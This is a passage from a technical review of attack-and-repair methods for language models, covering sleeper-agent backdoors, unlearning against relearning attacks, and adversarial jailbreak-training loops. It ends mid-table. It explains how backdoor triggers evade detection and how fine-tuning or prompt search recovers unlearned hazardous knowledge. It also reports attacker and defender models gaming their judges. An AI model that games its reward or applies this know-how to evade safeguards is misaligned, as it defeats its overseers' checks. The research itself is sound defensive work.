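The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had never seen any deceptive reasoning, contrary to what the original experiment would suggest. This model also had the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens of output compared with at least 127 million for the others. Changing only the optimiser changed whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. The researchers also removed the behaviour fairly easily from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

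Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because the trigger worked again after the researchers trained them to speak normally. The pirate training also lowered the models' scores on other tasks. In some runs that trained the models on ordinary helpful answers, the trigger stopped working and then started working again as training continued. The replication did not repeat the original adversarial training, so it does not test the original result for that method.

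*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more deliberate way to overwrite backdoors whose triggers are unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to try to displace the first, and then trains the model to unlearn the second. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. When the models had up to four backdoors at once, it erased only about 36%. Unlearning then removed most of the rest.

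So the fourth premise often fails, but a developer can't count on that. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't test whether later training has erased the behaviour, or notice if it comes back.

### Attacking internal activations

*Latent adversarial training* addresses the third premise by letting the attacker change the model's internal activations directly instead of having to find an input. Stephen Casper and colleagues used it in 2024 against backdoors and unforeseen attacks. Their attacker made the small internal changes that most reduced the model's chance of giving the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer.

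To write this down, split the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into an answer. If $y$ is the desired answer and $\tilde y$ the harmful one, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and the defender then adjusts the weights to lower $L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$. This has the same structure as adversarial training on images, but the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to activations instead of pixels. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack several layers at once, usually four, and changed only the activations that belonged to the prompt. The defender needs examples of the harmful behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger.

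Suppose a model has an internal signal $h$ that equals 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise, and that the model misbehaves when $h$ is above 0.5. An attacker who can only choose inputs has no practical way to raise $h$ above 0. An attacker who can add 0.6 to $h$ directly will trigger the misbehaviour, and the defender can then train against it. An attacker who can add only 0.4 won't find the misbehaviour, because $h$ stays below the threshold.

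The patch could also fail if training only raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The internal attack would then stop working, but the real factors would still set $h$ to 1 and trigger the behaviour. Latent attacks therefore cover more triggers, but they don't rule out displacement.

Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to a standard method that trains a model to prefer good answers over bad ones. They report that this made the method much better at removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown, and suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoors they tested used different triggers, such as the string "CalatheaOrnata". For that backdoor, the original model scored 2.64 for answer quality without the trigger. The standard method raised this score to 3.56, while the version with latent attacks raised it only to 3.08.

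The technique works well when the model represents the trigger as a simple internal signal. It is weaker when a backdoor designer has deliberately obfuscated the computation so that no small internal change produces the harmful answer. The technique can also push a model into internal states that no input would cause. A model that can predict what a dishonest person would do has to represent dishonest plans, and training against every internal change that turns those plans into behaviour could damage its ability to make such predictions.

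### Whether ordinary training could produce such a trigger

The first premise is easy to satisfy when somebody plants the behaviour, but much more doubtful for a model nobody has tampered with, since training doesn't directly reward a response that never occurs. The argument that the premise could still hold for such a model relies on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with a goal of its own reasons that behaving well in training will let it pursue that goal later. It wouldn't need to have practised the harmful response, because it could use the planning ability that training had developed for other tasks.

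Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* examined the consequences of ending up with a deceptive model, and that the researchers had supplied the deceptive reasoning themselves. The experiment therefore did not test whether models become deceptive naturally. Hubinger thought it difficult to predict whether a naturally deceptive model would be easier or harder to correct than one deliberately trained to deceive.

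Kaneko proves a limit on what an attacker can plant through *poisoning*, which means adding examples to the training data. Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule to label some inputs as triggers, and training on those labels produces a working backdoor. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and also get a model that recognises triggers. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Draguns and colleagues avoid this limit by tampering with the random numbers or the weights.

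Kaneko also tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

This weakens the second premise less than it may seem, because the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. An attacker could poison the data using one fixed 128-bit password as the trigger. Anyone who saw the poisoned examples could easily learn the trigger, but a tester who had not seen them would have no realistic chance of guessing it.

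The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes ordinary training as rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor. But trained networks are already hard to understand, so a trigger could be well hidden without formal cryptography.

### Detecting the trigger in use

A developer who can't find a trigger in advance may still recognise it when it arrives, which would make the fifth premise false. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's answers, since this can disrupt a backdoor that depends on precise small changes. But the developer has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can design around it.

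ARC analyses detection as a game. The attacker starts with an ordinary function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and creates a second function that differs from the first on the trigger and on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees either the ordinary function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. The *VC dimension* $d$ measures how many examples a learner needs and, for neural networks, is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on random inputs, which are unlikely to include the trigger, and raises an alarm if the suspect model disagrees with their majority vote.

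If the defender must run in polynomial time, the attacker can make detection impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. ARC also doubts that the imitation method would work against deceptive alignment, where the model's own reasoning would determine the trigger. The newly trained models might become deceptive too.

Hubinger's team had some success with a simpler detector. They asked a sleeper agent whether it was deceptively aligned and measured the difference between its internal activations for "yes" and for "no". This difference predicted well when the model was about to misbehave. Hubinger cautioned that the result might not carry over to naturally deceptive models, because the way the team planted the behaviour could have affected how the models represented it.

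A developer may also know things that the defender in ARC's game does not. The attacker in ARC's construction uses a secret key, and detection would be easy for a defender who had it. ARC suggests that a record of the whole training process might similarly help detect deceptive alignment, even if the finished model is too obscure to understand from its weights alone.

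## Repeated attack and repair in language-model unlearning

The guarantee that a loop ends assumes a fixed, bounded set of attacks. For image classifiers, the limit $\varepsilon$ on pixel changes bounds that set. An attacker who can retrain a language model faces no such limit. They choose the training examples, the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step. Every combination is a different attack, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try as many as they like.

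Enough training will teach a subject to any capable model, so the premise that some useful model resists every attack is also false. At best, unlearning can make relearning a subject as slow as learning it would be for a model that was never trained on it.

### How unlearning changes a model

Most unlearning methods start from a finished model, a forget set, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. The developer trains the model on a loss with two parts, one that damages its performance on the forget set and one that protects its performance on the retain set.

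The simplest unlearning method is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights at each step to make the forget text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, since the probability can always fall further, and it can ruin the whole model. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, trained a model to forget a set of books and found that its performance on the material it was supposed to keep also fell to nearly zero.

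*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adds a brake. It treats the forget text like a rejected answer in preference training, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{2}{1+\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)/\pi_\theta(x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the text $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.002 once the text is a thousand times less probable than under the original model, so training almost stops lowering its probability.

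*Representation misdirection* (RMU) defines its loss on the model's internal activations instead of its output. On forget text, training minimises $\lVert h-c\,u\rVert^2$, which pushes the activations $h$ at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector $u$ scaled by a constant $c$. The later layers then receive something close to noise. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain text near their original values.

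### A relearning attacker inside training

None of these methods includes an attacker. To build a loop on them, the developer simulates the relearning attack during training and updates the model against the result. If $A_T(\theta)$ stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned the model for $T$ steps, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(A_T(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

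The first term measures how badly the model behaves after the attack, and the second measures the loss of ordinary ability before the attack. The attack in the inner problem is now an entire training run, so computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters every later step of that run. As a shortcut, developers usually compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

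Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues made this approach prominent in 2024 with tamper-resistant training, known as TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the settings of TAR's official recipe for refusing harmful requests. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current model and pick one of three simulated attackers, which differ in their learning rates.
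2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 64 steps.
3. Every fourth step, measure how strongly the copy still prefers a safe answer to a harmful one, and compute the gradient that would strengthen that preference.
4. Apply these gradients to the original model, together with a term that protects its ordinary behaviour.
5. Throw the attacked copy away and start again from the updated model.

For hazardous knowledge, the third step uses a different safety goal. It rewards uncertainty in the attacked copy's next-word predictions, so that fine-tuning makes little progress.

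Each simulated attack is used for only one update of the model, so simulating long attacks takes a great deal of compute. An attacker outside the laboratory has to run only one attack, so they can make it much longer.

### Attacks on activations during unlearning

A developer can also simulate attacks on the activations instead of the weights. Hongbang Yuan and colleagues proposed *latent adversarial unlearning* in 2024. It follows the pattern of the latent adversarial training that Sheshadri and colleagues used against backdoors, but targets knowledge the model is supposed to lose. In the attack stage, the method holds the weights fixed and trains a vector that brings the forgotten answer back when added to the activations at one layer. In the defence stage, it holds the vector fixed and applies gradient ascent or NPO to the weights to make the answer improbable even with the vector in place.

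Adding a vector to the activations takes much less compute than simulating a training run, and it covers many jailbreak prompts at once, because they also work by changing activations. It covers relearning less directly, because fine-tuning changes every layer and affects the activations on every prompt, which a single added vector cannot imitate.

Yan and colleagues combine the two kinds of attack. They first train a small probe classifier to distinguish forget text from harmless text by the activations at one layer, including activations shifted in the direction that most confuses it. With the probe frozen, they then train the model until the probe classifies forget text as harmless. At the same time, they minimise

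$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$$

where $\ell_f$ is the unlearning loss and $\delta$ is a change to the weights. The model therefore has to keep its unlearning under the worst small change, a technique known as *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM).

They report better resistance to relearning and jailbreaks than earlier methods. The radius $\rho$ restores a fixed attack set in the formal problem, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within it. The frozen probe is also a weak adversary because, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets, the model can defeat one classifier while keeping information that another could recover.

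### What attackers recovered in 2024

The first generation of defences did badly against attacks they had not been trained against. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues tested benign relearning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmless data only loosely related to the forgotten material. Fine-tuning on public medical articles brought back hazardous biological knowledge, and fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter brought back passages from the books. A developer who simulates only attacks that use harmful data will therefore miss this kind of attack.

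In Deeb and Roger's test on facts left out of the attack, the models recovered about 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy.

Late in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined defences that developers had presented as durable, including TAR. They found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up, such as a new random seed or shuffled training data, could determine whether a defence appeared to hold. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested TAR against many attackers, but when such small changes matter, those tests provide little evidence about the settings between the ones tested.

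### PATCHER

PATCHER, the method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*, reduces the cost of long simulated attacks by using each one many times. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, and the method records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. The defender then takes 1,000 training steps on the loss

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,L(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,L(\theta)$$

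where $L$ is the loss on safe refusals. The model thus learns to refuse both as it stands and with the attacker's change added to its weights. PATCHER repeats this for 15 rounds with a fresh attack in each. It takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, compared with 2.5 times for TAR.

The method trains the model to refuse, and the tests count harmful answers, so neither addresses the knowledge stored in the model. The method aims to make suppression more durable. The work is still the clearest test in 2026 of what happens when a developer simulates longer relearning attacks.

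In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, nearly seven times as many as in training, on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in the AdvBench benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model that had received only refusal training. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the rates were 56.4% and 90.7%. The paper's tables give rates only after the attack, so they don't show how much the attack changed each model's rate.

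TAR did worse than plain refusal training on the small model, at 91.2%. This comparison puts TAR at a disadvantage, because PATCHER's developers limited it to 250 rounds to equalise the training budgets. When they tested TAR's officially released eight-billion-parameter model, the rate was 80.8%, somewhat better than refusal training.

They also analysed how long the simulated attack should be. Under smoothness assumptions, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

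$$\eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe the two loss functions. Longer simulated attacks reduce the second term. In the experiments, lengthening them from 50 steps to 300 helped a great deal, and going further helped less. The formula does not explain the size of this gain. With a real attack of 2,000 steps, the second term falls only from 1,950 to 1,700 units, so the limit on the error shrinks by at most 13% whatever the constants are.

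Reusing an attack also weakens the defense. Balcan and colleagues had found that taking several training steps against the same attack made a classifier less robust, and something similar happens with language models. When the defender refreshed the attack every 200 steps, AdvBench requests succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% when it was refreshed every 1,000 steps.

PATCHER's developers deserve credit for testing many changes to the attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after the attack, averaged over three benchmarks.

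| Change to the attack | Refusal training only | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful examples from another dataset (Toxic-DPO) | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| General instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Another optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Another optimiser (Muon) | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| First, 200 steps that make refusals less probable | 21.3 | 28.1 |
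| First, 1,000 steps that reward harmful answers over refusals | 40.7 | 42.1 |

PATCHER loses most of its advantage when the attack no longer resembles the simulated one, and in the last two rows it does slightly worse than refusal training. Raising the learning rate does the most damage. With common optimisers such as AdamW, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the weight can move in total. That limit is 0.003 in PATCHER's simulated attacks, 0.02 in the main test and 0.1 at the higher learning rate. The developers suggest simulating attackers with several learning rates and optimisers, as TAR already does with learning rates.

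The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on which model judges the replies. The figures above rely on one judge, Qwen3-Max, and count a reply as harmful only if it received the top score. When four other models judged the main test, PATCHER still performed best, but its average lead over refusal training shrank from 30 points to between three and six, about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

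One result does support the idea that training against weight changes has wider effects. PATCHER's training did not include jailbreaks, yet jailbreaks succeeded less often after it than after refusal training. An attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% after refusal training. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 95.5%.

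### Unlearning where relearning is slow

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, asked which parts of an unlearning update a relearning attack reverses, and then designed the update to avoid them. They did not simulate an attacker.

They recorded a model's activations on forget text and found the directions in which these vary most, known as the principal components. A few components account for most of the variation, and these dominant ones tend to reflect features that many texts share. Standard unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. With a simplified linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning has reversed after $T$ steps:

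$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

Their method, *minor-component unlearning* (MCU), therefore subtracts the average direction and the top few components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combine it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains certain layers to give outputs unrelated to their original ones, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

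The test comes from Deeb and Roger. The attacker trains the model on 80% of the unlearned facts, making 100 passes through the data for hazardous cybersecurity and biology knowledge and 30 passes for the years of historical events. The table shows percentage accuracy on the other 20% before and after this attack. The attack's result is the highest average accuracy at any stage. Guessing would score about 25%.

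| Method | Cyber: before | Cyber: after | Biology: before | Biology: after | Years: before | Years: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 68.4 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 | 27.9 | 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
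| The same + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 26.6 | 36.9 |
| The same + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, relearning restores nearly everything. The last three methods are far more resistant to relearning. The model with MCU also keeps almost all its general knowledge, scoring between 63.8% and 64.7% on a broad test where the original scored 65.1%.

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU adds only the last few points. On cybersecurity, adding SAM works better than adding MCU, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited. The test sets are also small, with about 41 questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so a three-point difference on biology is roughly one question.

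A control experiment supports the explanation. Cybersecurity accuracy after the attack is 36.9% if the method removes 32 components from the middle of the ranking instead of the top, and 37.6% if it removes 32 random directions. Both are close to the result without MCU.

Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack for methods like theirs. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on 80% of the forget set. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU and from 19.1% to 35.8% without it. On biology, it rose from 23.9% to 28.0% with MCU.

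They call this a strictly stronger threat model. The attacker does have more information, but on cybersecurity the attack recovered less from the MCU model than ordinary relearning did. An adaptive attacker could make better use of the theory, for example by amplifying the updates along minor components, which ordinary fine-tuning reverses slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that the updates for different texts mostly cancel out along these components, so amplifying them may not help, but the experiments don't test this.

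### Searching for prompts

Resistance to relearning doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that bring back forgotten answers. One language model rewrites the original question in many ways, the unlearned model answers, and a judge scores how much of the forgotten answer each reply contains. The best prompts become the starting point for the next generation. The search runs for up to five generations and tries at most 4,220 prompts per question.

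The unlearned models had not been trained against such a search. The table shows the percentage of questions whose answers each attack recovered. TOFU is a benchmark about invented authors, and the biology questions are multiple-choice with four options. The middle columns show the results when the attacker samples 1,000 replies without improving the prompt.

| Unlearning method | TOFU: plain question | TOFU: 1,000 samples | TOFU: REBEL | Biology: plain question | Biology: 1,000 samples | Biology: REBEL |
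|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO, a simpler version | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |

On the biology questions, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar ordinary accuracy and relearned at similar speeds, but the prompt search succeeded almost twice as often against NPO. On TOFU, it succeeded more often against SimNPO. A developer who patches only against relearning could therefore choose the method that is easier to attack with prompts.

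The success rates are hard to interpret because the model that writes the prompts knows the right answer. It is instructed not to include the answer, but in one published example it does. The question asks where a fictional author grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. Both the correct answer and the successful prompt mention Karachi and geology. The unlearned model had already named Karachi in reply to the original question, but the judge failed to count this.

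Scores on multiple-choice questions can also depend on how a model guesses, regardless of what it knows. A model that knew nothing and picked an option at random for each new wording would be right at least once in thousands of attempts, so it would score close to 100%. A model that always chose "B" would score about 25% however the attacker worded the question. In both published examples for SimNPO, the model at first put more than 80% of its probability on B, so its low success rate may partly reflect a fixed habit of choosing B.

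Rybak and colleagues do not report how often REBEL "recovers" answers from a model that never trained on TOFU. This control would be easy to run. TOFU's questions are about fictional authors, so the same model before it trained on the benchmark can serve as the baseline. Rybak and colleagues suggest using the prompts REBEL finds to train models in a loop, but they haven't done so.

### Routes without a loop

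Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the material out of the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats from the data before pretraining. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. Except for whatever the filter misses, a filtered model was never trained on the material, so it doesn't need a separate never-trained model as a baseline. But developers must decide what to exclude before training begins, and the model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt.

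*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a way to remove material after a model has been trained. The developer unlearns the material with an ordinary method, which may only suppress it, and then trains a new model with random weights to imitate the result. The new model learns the old one's behavior but has little opportunity to acquire the suppressed material. Another version uses less compute by starting from a copy of the old model with noise added to its weights. Adding more noise makes the unlearning more robust but requires more compute. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. That is still a lot of compute if the model is large and deletion requests keep coming.

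The third route is to build a model with parts that the developer can switch off. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide the neurons in certain layers into a shared group, which is always active, and a pool of "sinks". Each source of training data, such as one Wikipedia article, activates its own random selection of sinks. Facts found only in that source tend to be stored in those sinks, because they receive fewer conflicting updates from other sources than the shared neurons do. To make the model forget the source, the developer stops activating its selection.

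The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts that appeared only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

A second experiment used the seven Harry Potter books as the source and a comparison model that had never trained on them. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same speed as the comparison model learned them, and a search for adversarial prompts was about equally unsuccessful on both. Fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

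These are some of the best relearning results for any unlearning method, but the attacker in the test left the sinks off. The weights still contain the books, and a fixed rule maps the source's name to its sinks. Someone who has the weights and knows the rule can therefore recover the books without any training, using the name like the password to a password-locked model.

Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can delete a source permanently by setting its sinks to zero. But sources share sinks. In the Wikipedia model, each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks, so one deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, and after $n$ deletions a fraction $0.9875^n$ remains on average. Half would be gone after about 55 articles. Permanent deletion therefore suits a few large sources better than a steady stream of small requests. The experiments tested only switching sinks off, not deleting them permanently.

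The method also removes sources rather than subjects, so it is what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. To remove a dangerous technique that a hundred articles explain, the developer would have to group those articles into one source before training.

### How close looped methods come to the baseline

The best evidence that changing an existing model can come close to removing a capability comes from tests on biology. With 32 components removed instead of the eight used in the main results, MCU left accuracy at 25.6%, and relearning did not raise it. On another model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy went from 29.5% to 26.1%. A never-trained model should behave similarly in this test. However, MCU has no attack-and-patch loop. The closest result for a looped method is 28.5% on cybersecurity, from SAM, which searches for a damaging change to the weights before each update. The search covers only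 a small region around the current weights, but it seems to have helped against a much longer attack.

The evidence against removal is broader. PATCHER, which simulates the longest attacks, lost most of its advantage when the attacker changed the learning rate or the loss. TAR lost its apparent durability in the same way two years earlier. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, concludes that none of the methods it reviewed made a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. It also argues that hazardous knowledge is one of the cases where only that equivalence is a meaningful defence, because a determined attacker may have the weights.

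Neither the PATCHER nor the MCU experiments include a model that was never trained on the targeted material, so they can show that relearning has become slower but not that it is as slow as it would be in such a model. The MCU experiments use guessing accuracy as the baseline, but a model that never saw the facts might do better than guessing by using related knowledge. For PATCHER, the baseline is unclear, because a model that had never read anything harmful could still learn from 200 examples to comply with every request, and the judge might count its replies as harmful even if the instructions in them were useless.

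Ghosal and colleagues trained their comparison model for the Harry Potter experiment on fewer than four billion tokens, a small training run by current standards. Researchers could run the same test on a looped method at that size, applying identical attacks to the ordinary model and the retrained one at several learning rates.

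## Repeated training against jailbreaks and prompt injections

Relearning attacks require access to the model's weights. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot or agent can only send it text or leave text where the model will read it. Developers run their largest attack-and-patch loops to defend against these attackers. Since 2023, the attackers used for training in these loops have progressed from models that imitate old prompts to agents that test and revise their own prompts.

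### How the two models learn

Many recent loops train both models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker might write eight versions of a jailbreak, and a judge gives each one a reward. Training then makes version $i$ more or less likely according to

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If all eight versions fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. A defender that refuses every time, or complies every time, also learns nothing.

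Each side therefore needs an opponent it sometimes beats. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker alone first. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses models that read images as well as text. Before the loop begins, the attacker trains against an unhardened defender, and the defender gets brief training in refusing.

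The rewards also have to prevent cheating. An attacker rewarded for any answer may soften its request until it is harmless. AdvGRPO's attacker sometimes wrote the harmful answer itself instead of a prompt, so the method gives such messages no reward. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) rejects jailbreaks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. A defender can also cheat, by refusing everything or by switching to a language that the judge evaluates poorly. AdvGRPO cancels the defender's reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

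Loops also differ in which attacks they use to train the defender. SecTOW tries each attack several times, keeps it only if it works at least half the time, and adds an equal number of harmless requests.

### MART

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early loop of this kind, built at Meta without reinforcement learning. The loop started from about 1,700 hand-written harmful prompts. The attacker received a prompt that had worked and wrote a similar one. If the new prompt also worked, the pair became a training example for the next round. The defender trained only on those of its own answers that one reward model scored as safe and another scored as helpful.

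The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

In the second round the attacker did slightly better, even though the defender had improved on both fixed tests, but it then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer produced enough successful prompts to train on, although one in ten of its prompts still got past the defender. They suggested bringing in other attack methods or people at that point.

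The reward model's count of unsafe answers to the hand-written prompts fell by 85%, but human reviewers found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or just over half. The reward model's figure probably overstates the improvement, because the same model was also used to select the defender's training data.

Ge and colleagues also tried a different attacker, which searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt. The strings were very effective at first but much less so after one round of patching, and training on them did little to make the defender safer on prompts written in ordinary language.

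### Lifelong Safety Alignment

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) first used GPT-4o to extract strategies for their attacker from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, analyzed its failed attempts, proposed new strategies, and trained on the ones that worked. The defender was a model that earlier researchers had hardened. To limit forgetting, each patch started from this original defender instead of the latest version.

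They tested each stage on 100 harmful goals that the loop had not used, counting a goal as achieved if any of eight attempts worked.

| Stage | Goals achieved (%) |
|---|---|
| Start | 55 |
| Attacker trained | 73 |
| Defender patched | 4 |
| Attacker trained again | 9 |
| Defender patched again | 7 |

The first patch made a very large difference. The second changed the result by two goals, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment ended after the second patch.

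Wang and colleagues also ran the same attackers against another hardened model that took no part in the loop. Success rose from 39% to 57% after the first round of attacker training and to 60% after the second, so the low success rate against the patched defender was not due to a weaker attacker. The attackers also relied less on fiction and role-play, which made up about a quarter of the successes against the original defender and less than 5% against the patched one. Technical language and hypothetical questions took their place.

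The first patch did little to stop an adaptive attack from outside the loop. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after the first patch and 38% after the second. However, these rates rely on a simple rule for spotting success. A language-model judge rated most of the attempts against the original defender as failures.

### More answers but less harm

*CHASE* tests more directly whether patches carry over. Its attacker sees no examples of jailbreaks and has to discover its own by trial and error. Its reward is

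$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

where $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ rates how well it fulfils the original request. Because the parts are multiplied, an attack earns nothing if the defender refuses or if the answer has nothing to do with the request.

The defender receives a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with a bonus for a well-explained refusal. Reinforcement learning alone taught it to refuse only 48% of the attacks that had worked, because it usually either refused every time or complied every time when given the same prompt. The researchers therefore sampled many more answers, picked the best refusals, and fine-tuned the defender on these along with harmless requests.

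They then tested the defender against five kinds of attack not used in its training. PAIR revises a prompt after each refusal, TAP searches a tree of revisions, AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation, PAP uses persuasion, and the fifth translates requests into languages with little training data. The table shows the average harm score, from 0 to 1, over two benchmarks. The last column gives the scores for a defender that went through one round of the same training with PAIR's attacks instead of CHASE's.

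| Attack | Unpatched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 | 0.138 |
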